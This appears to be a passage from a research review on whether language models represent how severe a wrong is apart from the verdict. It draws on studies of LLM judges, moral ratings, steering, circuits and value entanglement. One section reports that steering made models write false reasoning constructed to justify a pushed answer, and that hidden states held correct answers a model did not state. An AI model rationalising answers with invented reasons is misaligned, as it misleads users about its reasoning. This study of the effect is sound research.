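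The models' harshness also sometimes varied with the quality of the essay. They scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Some of this compression toward the middle is a statistical artefact. An essay can land in the bottom fifth because a human marked it too low by mistake, and a model that marks it correctly will then look generous. Sunkavalli checked for this on English essays with two human raters, using one rater's marks to sort the essays and the other's to measure the models' error. All 11 models tested still compressed the marks on two of the four sets of essays. The compression was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth, a set of long narratives.

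Where compression is real, the model scores too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top. Adding a constant to the scores can't correct this, because the scale needs to be stretched. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reviews some studies that report compression in ratings of summaries and dialogue, so it isn't limited to essays. Compression might also explain part of Chun's result, because a judge that avoids the ends of the scale changes its score less for the same change in a comment, which gives it a shorter vector and therefore a shallower slope.

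Similar accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts can also hide differences in leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models on judging whether 600 answers to hard questions were correct, with the true answers provided. Every combination of model, prompt and reasoning effort was 92.7–98.3% accurate. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors that were acceptances of a wrong answer, differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. More detailed prompts lowered leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%. These percentages are based on few cases, since the average accuracy of 96.5% leaves only about 21 errors per judge. Leniency also reflects where a judge puts its cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect", which is closer to confidence than to severity.

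### Is a judge equally harsh about everything?

If strength were fully separate from content, a harsh judge should be about equally harsh whatever it judges. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested this on the same hate speech collection that Chun used. They relied on a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) had used to build the collection's original scale. For two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", it says:

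log odds of the more hateful answer = comment − question − rater − step

The first term is how hateful the comment is. The second is how demanding the question is, since a comment must be more hateful for a rater to agree that it calls for genocide than that it is disrespectful. The third is the rater's own threshold, and the last depends on which two answers are being compared. A rater whose threshold is one unit lower has 2.7 times the odds of choosing the more hateful answer, for every comment and every question. Harshness and content are therefore separate by assumption, so the informative cases are those the model fits badly.

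Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ranked comments in an order close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.916. All nine also had lower thresholds than the median human, so they called comments hateful more readily. At first, these results seem to fit the assumption that models and humans judge the same content but with different strength.

But the thresholds depended on the question. Relative to their general thresholds, the models had lower thresholds for applying the overall label "hate speech" and generally higher ones for saying that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. When Sachdeva and Boudol let the threshold vary with the group under attack, 82 of the 126 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims and generally higher ones for comments about gay people. Reversing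 the order of the questions also raised the thresholds of four models significantly.

Models' ratings of everyday wrongs also depend on content. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models, all now several generations old, to rate 116 short scenarios from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". On average, the models were harsher than a representative US sample about violations of care, fairness and liberty, but milder about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity, so a single overall harshness setting could not produce both differences.

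A cleaner experiment keeps the act fixed and changes the user's job. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, ran 12,000 conversations with two small older models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The user first talked about their work in one of 20 jobs, without expressing any moral view, and then asked, in the same words for every job, how wrong an act was from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36.2 points across jobs. Gemini's rating for killing stayed close to its average of 99.5, though the scale's limit of 100 left it little room to rise.

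The content of a judgment may change even when only its strength appears to. GPT-4.1 mini gave cheating its highest rating when the user was a casino pit boss, but it may have interpreted "cheating" as cheating in a casino and so rated a different act. Induced disgust seems to have a more uniform effect. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), it mostly raised models' condemnation across different acts, and models still tended to condemn more harmful acts more strongly.

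### When one person does two things

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 229 acts, assigned each to one of five moral foundations and had a language model separately label its intensity from −2 (extreme wrong) to +2 (extreme virtue). For example, returning a lost wallet is a +1, and running into a burning building to save a stranger is a +2. Three people labelled the acts independently, and their median intensity matched the model's label for 90.4% of the acts. The intensity label separates strength from the kind of act but not from the verdict, because its sign still shows whether the act is judged wrong or virtuous.

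Ten other models then saw only the descriptions and chose which of two people was morally better. Zhang and colleagues turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. An act gains points by winning comparisons. They did the same for 160 imaginary people who had each done two things. The sum of the ratings for a person's two acts explained 73% of the variation in these people's ratings.

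Part of the rest was systematic. Every model rated someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above someone with two minor virtues, by 35 points on average, although their acts had almost the same total rating. The effect is small, since a 35-point lead under the standard Elo formula means winning about 55% of direct comparisons. People were less consistent. When 25 participants judged five such pairs, they favored the same person as the models 62% of the time.

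On the negative side, two minor wrongs ranked above one extreme wrong combined with a minor virtue, though the totals there were less evenly matched. Extreme acts seem to get extra weight whether they are good or bad. A single signed number per act can produce this pattern without a separate measure of strength. Suppose one person's acts have values of 3 and −1, and another's have values of 1 and 1. Both add up to 2. If a model multiplies each value by its own size before adding, the totals become 9 − 1 = 8 and 1 + 1 = 2, and the person with the extreme virtue ranks higher. The same rule gives an extreme wrong extra weight. Zhang and colleagues found that a curved relationship with the total couldn't explain the effect, but that doesn't rule out a rule that stretches each act's value before adding.

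The kind of act also made a small difference. People with a loyalty act in their profile received ratings about 10 points higher than their totals predicted, and people with a care act about 9 points lower. Only one act represented each combination of foundation and intensity, so these differences could be due to the particular acts rather than their kind.

### A harsher judgment or a higher number?

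Asking a model to choose between two people avoids numbers, but it can't reveal how harsh the model is overall, because the choices don't change if the model judges everyone more harshly by the same amount. Ratings can reveal harshness but, like the essay marks, they also depend on how the model uses numbers.

Suppose three models rate how wrong it was to keep the banknote, from 0 (not wrong) to 10 (extremely wrong). Model A internally judges it a 2 and writes 2. Model B judges it a 4 and writes 4. Model C judges it a 2 but tends to write numbers two points too high, so it also writes 4. Only B judges the act to be worse than A does.

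Some measured differences seem to come from the answer format. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate the toxicity of the same sentences on four scales and converted all the scores to a range of 1 to 7. Changing only the scale shifted the average score by as much as 0.93 points. Most of this came from the scale that ran from −3 to 3, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". When Sunkavalli asked models to give the same essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones, the harshness of some models changed by more than half a standard deviation of the human marks.

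*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) introduces a test for number habits. It reverses the scale, converts the scores back, and compares how much they differ from the original scores with how much scores vary when the original question is repeated. If 10 now means "not wrong", model B should write 6, which converts back to its original score of 4. Model C should write 8 but adds its usual two points and writes 10, which converts back to 0 instead of its original 4.

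The reversal wouldn't expose a fourth model that judges the banknote a 2 but avoids calling anything nearly harmless, in words or numbers. That habit depends on what the answer means, so it would persist after the reversal and look the same as a harsher judgment. Telling the two apart requires examining hidden states, in particular to find out whether the model evaluates the act before it works out how to express the answer.

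## Is there one internal scale for every verdict?

If a model evaluates an act before it works out how to express the answer, it may give every act a single score, as in the one-number model. That score would be enough for a verdict, a rating or a comparison of two acts, so there would be little need for a second number to represent severity. Similarly, common currency theory proposes that the human brain converts very different rewards into one kind of signal so that it can compare them.

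### From opposition to support

The best evidence for such a score comes from judgments of opinions rather than acts. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave the open model Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one format the model answered A for support or B for opposition, and in the other it rated its support from 0 to 9.

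Lu and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and ran a principal component analysis at each of the model's 48 layers. They used 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about as many as it opposed. The first components from the two formats correlated most strongly at layer 28, at 0.761. At that layer, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's decision. They call this direction the judgment axis.

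Lu and colleagues then compared the judgment axis with axes from two other tasks. The model classified 80 words as positive or negative, which gave a valence axis, and judged 100 claims about alphabetical order, such as whether "a" comes before "b", which gave a truth axis. The words' positions on the valence axis correlated at 0.964 with their positions on the judgment axis. The claims' positions on the truth axis and the judgment axis correlated at 0.995. Lu and colleagues renamed the judgment axis the valence-assent axis because it seems to cover both what the model treats as good and what it accepts as true.

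The axes themselves are less similar than these correlations may suggest. The valence axis correlates with the judgment axis at only 0.556, and the truth axis at only 0.640. Suppose true claims sit at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), the truth axis is (1, 0), and the judgment axis is (0.6, 0.8). The claims' positions are then 1 and −1 along the truth axis, and 0.6 and −0.6 along the judgment axis. These positions correlate perfectly, though the cosine similarity between the axes is only 0.6. When a task has two possible answers, almost any direction that separates them gives a high correlation like this. It is surprising that a direction found from opinions also separates true claims from false ones, but the model may still use different, overlapping directions for opinions and truth.

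Steering gave similar results. Adding multiples of the judgment axis at layer 28 changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be, both when it chose between the letters M and N and when it gave a number from 0 to 9. This rules out the possibility that the axis only encodes the letter A or B. Steering also changed which word the model picked from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on pairs such as "apple" and "banana". The same steering worked on the opinion statements, but success there was almost guaranteed, because Lu and colleagues had limited the steering strengths to a range in which average support rose steadily in both formats. They hadn't done this for the headlines.

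The pattern held in all eight models tested, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In each model, the axes from the two answer formats correlated above 0.7 at a layer between 42% and 74% of the way through the network. The overlap with valence varied more, from 0.33 in Mistral-7B to 0.68 in Qwen2.5-7B.

In the smaller models, the axis tracks the model's own answers more closely than the facts. Qwen2.5-3B got 69% of the alphabet questions right. The axis ranked a claim the model accepted above one it rejected 99.9% of the time, but ranked a true claim above a false one only 72% of the time. In Qwen2.5-72B, the axis tracked the truth (99.9%) more closely than the model's own answers (94%), so the hidden state seems to have held correct answers that the model did not give.

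None of this concerns severity directly. A rating of 9 means complete support for an opinion, not that an act was very good, and a strong preference for A over B is closer to confidence than to severity. It is also unclear whether individual judgments move gradually along the axis. The average rating would rise smoothly even if each statement's rating jumped from 2 to 7, provided the jumps happened at different steering strengths.

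### Does the second component carry intensity?

The second dimension in the plot of the layer-28 hidden states matters more for this report than the first. Lu and colleagues write that this component "appears to capture additional variation related to judgment strength". In their discussion, they say it seems to encode evaluative intensity, but they call this analysis preliminary. They also suggest it may reflect something like confidence. If it does encode intensity, the model represents a judgment with two numbers, and the case for a single scale is much weaker.

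But a bent scale would produce the same plot, as in the five-judgment example. The second component's low correlation with the verdict does little to rule this out. Lu and colleagues report that no component after the first correlated with the decision above 0.3 in absolute value. Positions on different principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so their squared correlations with the decision can add up to at most 1. The first component accounts for 0.892², or 0.80. That leaves 0.20 for all the others together, so none of them could have exceeded about 0.45, whatever it represents.

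Lu and colleagues colour each statement in this plot by the logit of support, which measures how much more likely the model is to answer "support" than "oppose". This measure of strength may reflect confidence rather than severity, as may the probability of "unsafe" in the moderation models.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) compared components with human ratings of emotion words. Nobody has made an equivalent comparison for the judgment axis. Components do not always match human ratings. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), 14 of 21 sets of emotion vectors had a first component that correlated above 0.8 with human valence ratings, but only four also had a second component that matched arousal.

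Lu and colleagues' existing data could provide a partial test. If the two components lie on a curve, the first component and its square should predict the second, apart from noise. A researcher could subtract that prediction and check whether what remains still tracks how extreme the model's rating is. If it doesn't, the curve is enough to explain the second component's link to extremity. If it does, the result would be harder to interpret. The first component measures the verdict imperfectly, so the second might add information about how extreme the rating is even if both came from the same curve.

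A new experiment would settle more if it compared statements that the model judges neutral but that differ in stakes. One could be about assisted dying, where the model finds the arguments evenly balanced, and the other about the colour of office envelopes. The assisted dying statement would score higher on the second component only if that component measured stakes separately from the verdict.

The researcher would then steer along the second component, whereas Lu and colleagues steered only along first components. If intensity is represented separately, steering in the positive direction should move a rating of 2 towards 0 and a rating of 7 towards 9, and leave neutral statements in the middle. Random vectors of the same length should not have this effect. To support any conclusion about severity, the experiment would also have to work on wrongs and good acts that people have rated for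 how bad or good they are.

### Reasons that follow the verdict

Steering along the first component changes the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B to write out its reasoning before answering questions with known answers, and steered it towards the truth or away from it. In one task, it judged the alphabetical order of 30 pairs of words. Steering led it to write that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues call this a coherent hallucination, because the reasoning supports the answer but rests on a false claim.

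The second task had 30 factual questions. On one about toads and frogs, the model stressed the animals' differences when steered towards "no" and their biological relationship when steered towards "yes". Here it could support either answer partly by choosing which facts to mention.

Lu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the types of reasoning. From their coefficients, going from no steering to the strongest push against the truth multiplies the odds of each flawed type, relative to sound reasoning, by roughly these factors:

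| Type of reasoning | Alphabetical order | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| False, but supports the answer | 11 | 19 |
| True, but contradicts the answer | 8 | 15 |
| False, and contradicts the answer | 8 | 18 |

Lu and colleagues describe the result as the "subordination of reasoning", in which the axis causes the model to construct a justification. The first row fits that description, but the other two don't, because the reasons didn't match the answer. The likelihood of all three types rose by broadly similar factors, so some of the effect may be general damage from strong steering.

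For 30 debatable statements, from social issues to conspiracy theories, the model wrote a critical evaluation and a one-sentence conclusion. Steering moved the conclusion (coefficient 0.79) more than the reasoning (0.47). Under the strongest push towards opposition, 66.7% of the arguments still counted as sound, compared with 36.7% under the strongest push towards support. The choice of statements may explain some of this gap, since it is easier to argue soundly against the claim that aliens have visited Earth than for it.

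All eight models produced more coherent hallucinations on the factual questions as the steering grew stronger, and larger models were not less affected. The alphabet task gives less evidence of generality because Lu and colleagues excluded four of the eight models, which scored below 80% on it without steering.

If moral severity lies on this axis, a push meant to make the model judge the theft of the pensioner's savings less harshly could make it approve of the theft, as in the one-number model, and also argue for it, for example by claiming that the pensioner didn't need the money. Lu and colleagues didn't test moral cases like this, but their results would predict this outcome.

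### One evaluation, several answer formats

Lu and colleagues read the hidden state just before the answer, so their axis may mix the evaluation itself with preparations for expressing it. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these stages in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They started from the familiar problem that a model's verdict can change with the answer format. For example, Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

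A single internal quantity could produce both answers. Suppose the model represents the similarity as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One later component divides the scale into five equal bands and outputs "3". Another outputs "Yes" only above 0.6, so it outputs "No". The verdict comes from applying a cut-off to the degree, without a separate severity number.

Feldhus and colleagues looked for this arrangement in five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The models judged grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how positive a restaurant or shop review is, and how helpful an answer is. None of the tasks involved moral judgment. Each task had one version answered with a rating from 1 to 5 and another answered in words, usually yes or no.

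Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that account for most of a behaviour. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each token. Each test used two prompts with opposite correct answers, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. For each connection, they estimated how much the expected rating would change if the connection carried its signal from the other prompt. The expected rating is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so if a model gives 3 and 4 a probability of 50% each, its expected rating is 3.5.

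In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between the two prompts. Grammar in Gemma-3-12B, for example, had about 1.46 million candidate connections.

Feldhus and colleagues call the components shared by the rating and yes/no circuits the "Latent Evaluator", and the components specific to one format "Task Formatters". In Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits, three attention heads served both formats, nine served only ratings and five served only yes/no answers. The formatters that produce the final answer sit mostly in late layers. When the researchers translated the shared components' signals into words from the model's vocabulary, the top words included "confirm", "verify" and "identical". These words resemble the "assent" half of Lu and colleagues' axis, though such a translation shows only a correlation.

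The evidence that the shared signal is graded comes from steering. In one attention head of Gemma-3-12B, Feldhus and colleagues trained a procedure to find the single direction that best transferred the model's rating from one prompt to another. Pushing along that direction changed a similarity rating from 3 to 4, and the probabilities of the two ratings shifted smoothly. The push needed was roughly the size of the natural difference between two prompts, whereas Shih and colleagues needed vectors dozens of times the natural size to change a model's language or tense. Moving one judgment to the next step on the scale is also better evidence for a graded quantity than a smooth average over many statements.

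The direction also affected judgments on other subjects. When the researchers added vectors from the grammar task at all the shared components, Qwen2.5-7B's average rating for whether one sentence follows from another rose from 2.75 to 4.94, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 3.32 to 4.98. In Gemma-3-12B, they also tried random vectors of the same length, which lowered the ratings in all 20 runs.

### Where the shared signal fails

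If ratings and yes/no answers use the same quantity, moving it from one format to the other should change the answer. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the shared components while a model gave something a high rating. They then inserted those signals while the model was about to give a negative verbal answer. This table shows how often the answer became positive:

| Model | Sentence similarity | One sentence follows from another | Helpfulness |
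|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 4.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.0% | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.8% | 0.7% | 5.3% |

The transfer was nearly complete across these tasks only in Qwen2.5-7B. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer in the other models to the formatters. They argue that the evaluation reaches these late components, but that the components don't use a signal recorded in a different format. They concede that a failed transfer could also mean that the evaluation itself differs between formats.

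The reverse transfer worked even less well. A steering vector from the yes/no version of the similarity task did not reliably raise ratings in any of the five models. The average rating moved by less than 0.1 in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, but it fell by 0.78 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.66 in Gemma-3-12B, and rose by 0.43 in Llama-3.1-8B. Feldhus and colleagues describe the changes as negligible, which fits only the first two models.

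This seems to conflict with the findings of Lu and colleagues, whose axis came from A/B answers but also changed 0–9 ratings in some of the same models. However, they altered the whole hidden state around the middle of the network, while Feldhus and colleagues altered selected components, many of them in later layers. Perhaps the two formats share more of their representation in the middle layers than in those components. Running both methods on the same task would test this.

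Gemma-3-12B fits the account worst. For helpfulness and reviews, restoring 200 connections recovered almost none of its judgment. Deleting its shared evaluator also reduced its accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 79% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random components reduced it to 56%. In the other four models, deleting the evaluator generally damaged knowledge less than random deletion did. Yet Gemma-3-12B also provides the clearest demonstration of graded control, the change from 3 to 4, on a task where its circuit was easy to isolate. A model can therefore have a clear scale for one kind of judgment but not for another.

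These circuits also have a more basic limit as evidence about strength. On a scale from "not similar" to "very similar", the verdict and the degree are the same property, so a separate strength number would have nothing to represent. Reviews are a better comparison with moral judgment, because they run from very negative to very positive with a neutral middle. But Feldhus and colleagues built their pairs from one-star and five-star reviews only. Both are extreme, so a strength number would have about the same value in each and would cancel out when the method compared them. The search would therefore miss a component for strength even if the model had one, though it could still find a component for verdict.

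Pairs of one-star and two-star reviews would fix this, because the strength would change while the verdict stayed negative. The researchers could then check whether the components that separate five stars from one also separate one from two. For moral verdicts, the equivalent pair is the kept banknote and the emptied savings.

### When morality affects grammar and prices

If a model rates good deeds, grammatical sentences and valuable objects on the same internal scale, it should also sometimes confuse these kinds of value. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this in *Value Entanglement* with 17 acts, from planning an attack on a crowd to donating a kidney. They wrote each act at four levels of grammatical error, giving 68 sentences. In another 68, they kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's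 wrist during the kidney donation.

People judged the properties separately, and their ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05, but many models did not separate them. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about funding clean water with one's retirement money, although that sentence contains a small error as printed in Cho and colleagues' paper.

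The confusion varied a lot between models. These are correlations between a model's ratings and either the morality of the act or the object's retail price (on a logarithmic scale):

| Model | Grammar rating with morality | Price rating with morality | Price rating with actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
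| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

OLMo's price ratings depended far more on whether the act was good than on what the object cost. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two Claude models tested and some large open models showed almost no such confusion. Still, the number of parameters didn't predict the effect across models, though models from the same family tended to show similar results. The hidden states of both base and instruction-tuned models showed the overlap, so it probably begins before models learn to follow instructions.

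The influence also ran in one direction, from moral value to grammar and price. In every chat model tested, moral ratings correlated at 0.91 or more with human moral ratings, and hardly at all with grammar or price. If the models used a single shared number, bad grammar should make an act seem worse, just as a bad act makes grammar seem worse. The results fit better with separate representations of the three kinds of value, in which moral value influences the other two.

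The hidden states support this reading. Cho and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of value. In Qwen2.5-7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at up to 0.75. For morality and price, the correlation went from 0.37 in an early layer of the same network to −0.80 in a middle one, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale for every verdict.

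Cho and colleagues then intervened on the moral direction. Ordinary ablation had no reliable effect, so they subtracted twice as much, which flips the moral part of the hidden state instead of deleting it. In the toy model this would turn (2, 5) into (2, −5) rather than (2, 0). In Qwen2.5-7B's middle layers, the flip reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. Its grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, didn't change. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B gave similar results.

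If the model used the same number for price and morality, flipping morality would also have flipped price and made the price ratings worse. The model evidently had information about prices that moral value had been masking. It is less clear why the flip helped, since it might have reversed the moral bias instead of removing it. The model may store moral value more than once, as Jiang's small sequence models did with bracket counts, in which case the flipped copy could cancel out the others.

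The intervention doesn't fully establish whether price and morality ratings can be controlled separately. Flipping the price direction didn't change the price ratings, which were already poor, so the test couldn't show whether they can change while morality ratings stay fixed.

Cho and colleagues also can't say whether the severity of a wrong affects models' grammar and price ratings, as the verdict does. Their main statistical tests group the acts only as moral, neutral or immoral, without accounting for how bad each wrong is. Only seven of the 17 acts are wrongs, and people rated the correctly written versions between about −6 and −10, so even the mildest, spreading rumours about a neighbour and taking credit for a colleague's work, are fairly serious. Adding minor wrongs, such as keeping a found banknote, would show whether the models' ratings fall further as the wrong gets worse or drop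 by the same amount for any act they judge wrong.

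## Is the kind of wrong stored apart from the verdict?

Cho and colleagues compared moral value with grammar and price, which have little to do with each other. The standards people apply to conduct are more closely related. Emptying a pensioner's savings is immoral, interrupting a speaker is rude and skipping a safety check is unwise, but all three are bad. A model could have a separate evaluation for each standard. It could also use one evaluation for all of them and record the standard separately, in which case the kind of wrong could change while the verdict stayed the same.

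### One evaluation for theft and bad manners

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested these possibilities in 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A prompt like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is hard to interpret because it has a moral subject, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the model's answer could be responding to any of these. To tell them apart, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one to three tokens and call for opposite judgments:

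| Standard | Better | Worse | Rest of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting | Mocking | a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | Inspecting | Forgetting | the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting | Avoiding | the host when you arrive at a party |
| Taste | Trimming | Hacking | the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying | Trusting | a surprising statistic before citing it |

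Other pairs described good and bad things that involved no conduct to judge, such as harvests. Five annotators who didn't know the intended standards rated 242 pairs, and Liga and colleagues kept 227: 80 moral pairs, 107 about the other four standards and 40 descriptive ones. The annotators rated how much the difference in each pair was a moral matter, from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the pairs about other standards averaged 0.2.

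Each prompt ended in "is morally" or just "is", after two example sentences about good and bad things. The score was the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "good" and "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "bad" and "wrong". The difference between the two versions' scores served as the model's judgment of the pair.

The main experiment changed one attention head at a time. The model read the phrase about mocking the child, but with that head's output replaced by its output from the phrase about comforting the child. If the score rose, the head carried some of the difference between the two. The researchers then divided each head's effect by the summed effects of all heads on the same pair. Without this step, most heads would have seemed specific to moral content. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger raw effects on an earlier set of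 moral pairs than on neutral controls.

For each model, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads that looked most specific to morality in that earlier search. They divided these heads' share on the new moral pairs by the same heads' share on pairs about the other four standards. Across the 14 models, the average ratio was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. If the heads specialised in morality, the ratio would be well above 1, but the highest for any model in either format was 1.22. The heads did matter, because their share was four to five times that of ten random heads even without "morally" in the prompt.

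Removing the ten heads, by replacing their output with its average, also affected all the standards. With "morally" in the prompt, the gap shrank by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the others. Without that word, the medians were 18% and 21%. On 400 short scenarios from ETHICS, a separate benchmark of moral judgments, removing the heads also cut the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for random heads.

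On prompts ending in "is", the heads carried the same share for winning or losing a raffle, which isn't conduct, as for behaving politely or rudely. This resembles the judgment axis that Lu and colleagues described. The models also have a direction like that axis. Liga and colleagues computed a vector from the average unacceptable phrase to the average acceptable one. Adding it late in the network improved all 14 models' evaluations of every kind of phrase. Vectors computed separately from the moral pairs and from the other standards had cosine similarities of 0.72–0.94.

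Cho and colleagues found more separation between kinds of value, perhaps because they asked a different question about each kind. Here, every prompt called for a word like "good" or "bad", so some of the sharing may come from the question. The evidence was weaker when models instead chose between the two versions as options A and B. On moral pairs, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of 20 random sets in only 6 of the 14 models.

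### The model still has the standard

Although these heads treat every standard alike, the models can distinguish between them. When the prompt gave five examples and then ended in "is a matter of", each of the 14 models gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81–92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The models' hidden states carry information about the kind of wrong even when the prompt calls only for a verdict. Liga and colleagues tested the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters on prompts ending in "is", where the next word only has to say whether something is good or bad. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates what words a hidden state would lead to if the remaining layers acted on it linearly. At the best layer, the estimated probability of words like "morality" was higher for a random moral pair than for a random pair about another standard 95–99%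 of the time.

The output of the ten heads also contains this information. A linear classifier given only that output identified the right standard out of five with a median accuracy of 83%. It did equally well on the output of ten random heads, so the standard seems to be available in many parts of the network.

A classifier could succeed just by recognising topics, since theft is more likely to come up in moral pairs and tents in prudential ones. To check for this, the researchers wrote 35 sets of "twins" that share a scenario but usually differ in who bears the consequences. In one set, the moral twin is about driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and the prudential twin is about not fastening your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs gave the moral twin a higher moral score about 90% of the time. That makes topic an unlikely explanation, although a classifier that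 only detected mentions of other people might also do well.

Liga and colleagues tested whether the verdict depends on the standard. They took the direction that the lens associates with moral words rather than words for the other standards, and either removed it from the hidden state at one layer or swapped it for another standard's direction. On prompts ending in "is", this lowered the gap on moral pairs by 2–11% in seven of the eight models. The gap for the other standards fell by about half as much or not at all. With "morally" in the prompt, the effect was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

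Removing this direction therefore leaves most of a moral verdict intact. But as with Jiang's bracket counts, the model may have other copies of the same information, so the verdict could depend on the standard more than these small effects suggest.

Adding the standard had a larger side effect. The researchers subtracted the average representation of phrases about other standards from that of moral phrases. Adding the resulting vector late in the network raised the probability of moral words after "is a matter of" by 6–39 percentage points, as intended. But on prompts ending in "is", it made the model's evaluation of every kind of phrase, including phrases about harvests, more negative by 5–51% of the usual gap. The vector points partly towards "bad" in most models, with a cosine similarity to the verdict vector between −0.01 and −0.47.

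Liga and colleagues attribute this to the negative tone of the moral pairs. Even a justified act can involve something unpleasant, such as a dying child or stolen medicine. A vector intended to change only the kind of wrong could therefore also make a model harsher.

### Do the effects grow with severity?

The annotators also rated how much worse the worse version was, from 1 (a little) to 3 (very much), which would have allowed a direct test. But Liga and colleagues used the ratings only to compare moral pairs with equally rated pairs about other standards. The ratios hardly changed, at 0.99 with "morally" and 0.90 without it. Liga and colleagues don't report whether any internal effect was larger for pairs with higher ratings. The ratings are also noisy, with agreement between annotators of 0.335 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.977 for which version was better.

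The main measure couldn't have detected severity anyway, because it is a share of the total effect and doesn't reflect how large that total is. Suppose the ten heads have a combined effect of 0.1 for an insult, out of 0.4 for all heads, and 0.2 for a broken arm, out of 0.8. Both effects double with severity, but the ten heads' share stays at 25%.

The score similarly doesn't distinguish mild from severe judgments, because "bad" and "terrible" are both among the 14 negative words and their probabilities count equally. If a model gives "bad" 60% and "terrible" 20% for the insult, and the reverse for the broken arm, the total is 80% both times. Comparing the probabilities of "terrible" and "awful" with those of "bad" and "poor" would bring the score closer to severity, though it might also reflect expressed force. Liga and colleagues have released their ratings and results, so other researchers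 could check whether raw effects rise with the rating among the moral pairs alone.

The seatbelt example and the other twins like it come closest to a difference in strength. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the gap was significantly larger when the harm fell on others than when the same harm fell on oneself, and it was significantly smaller in none. Models may judge endangering a child to be worse than endangering oneself. But the standard and the severity change together in these twins, so the result doesn't show that either can change alone.

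### What do moral directions have in common?

A component of the hidden state that responds to every kind of wrong might represent severity, or it might only distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones. In another part of the same study, Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. In Llama-3.2-1B, they found 91 features that separated the two kinds of prompt, with an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones.

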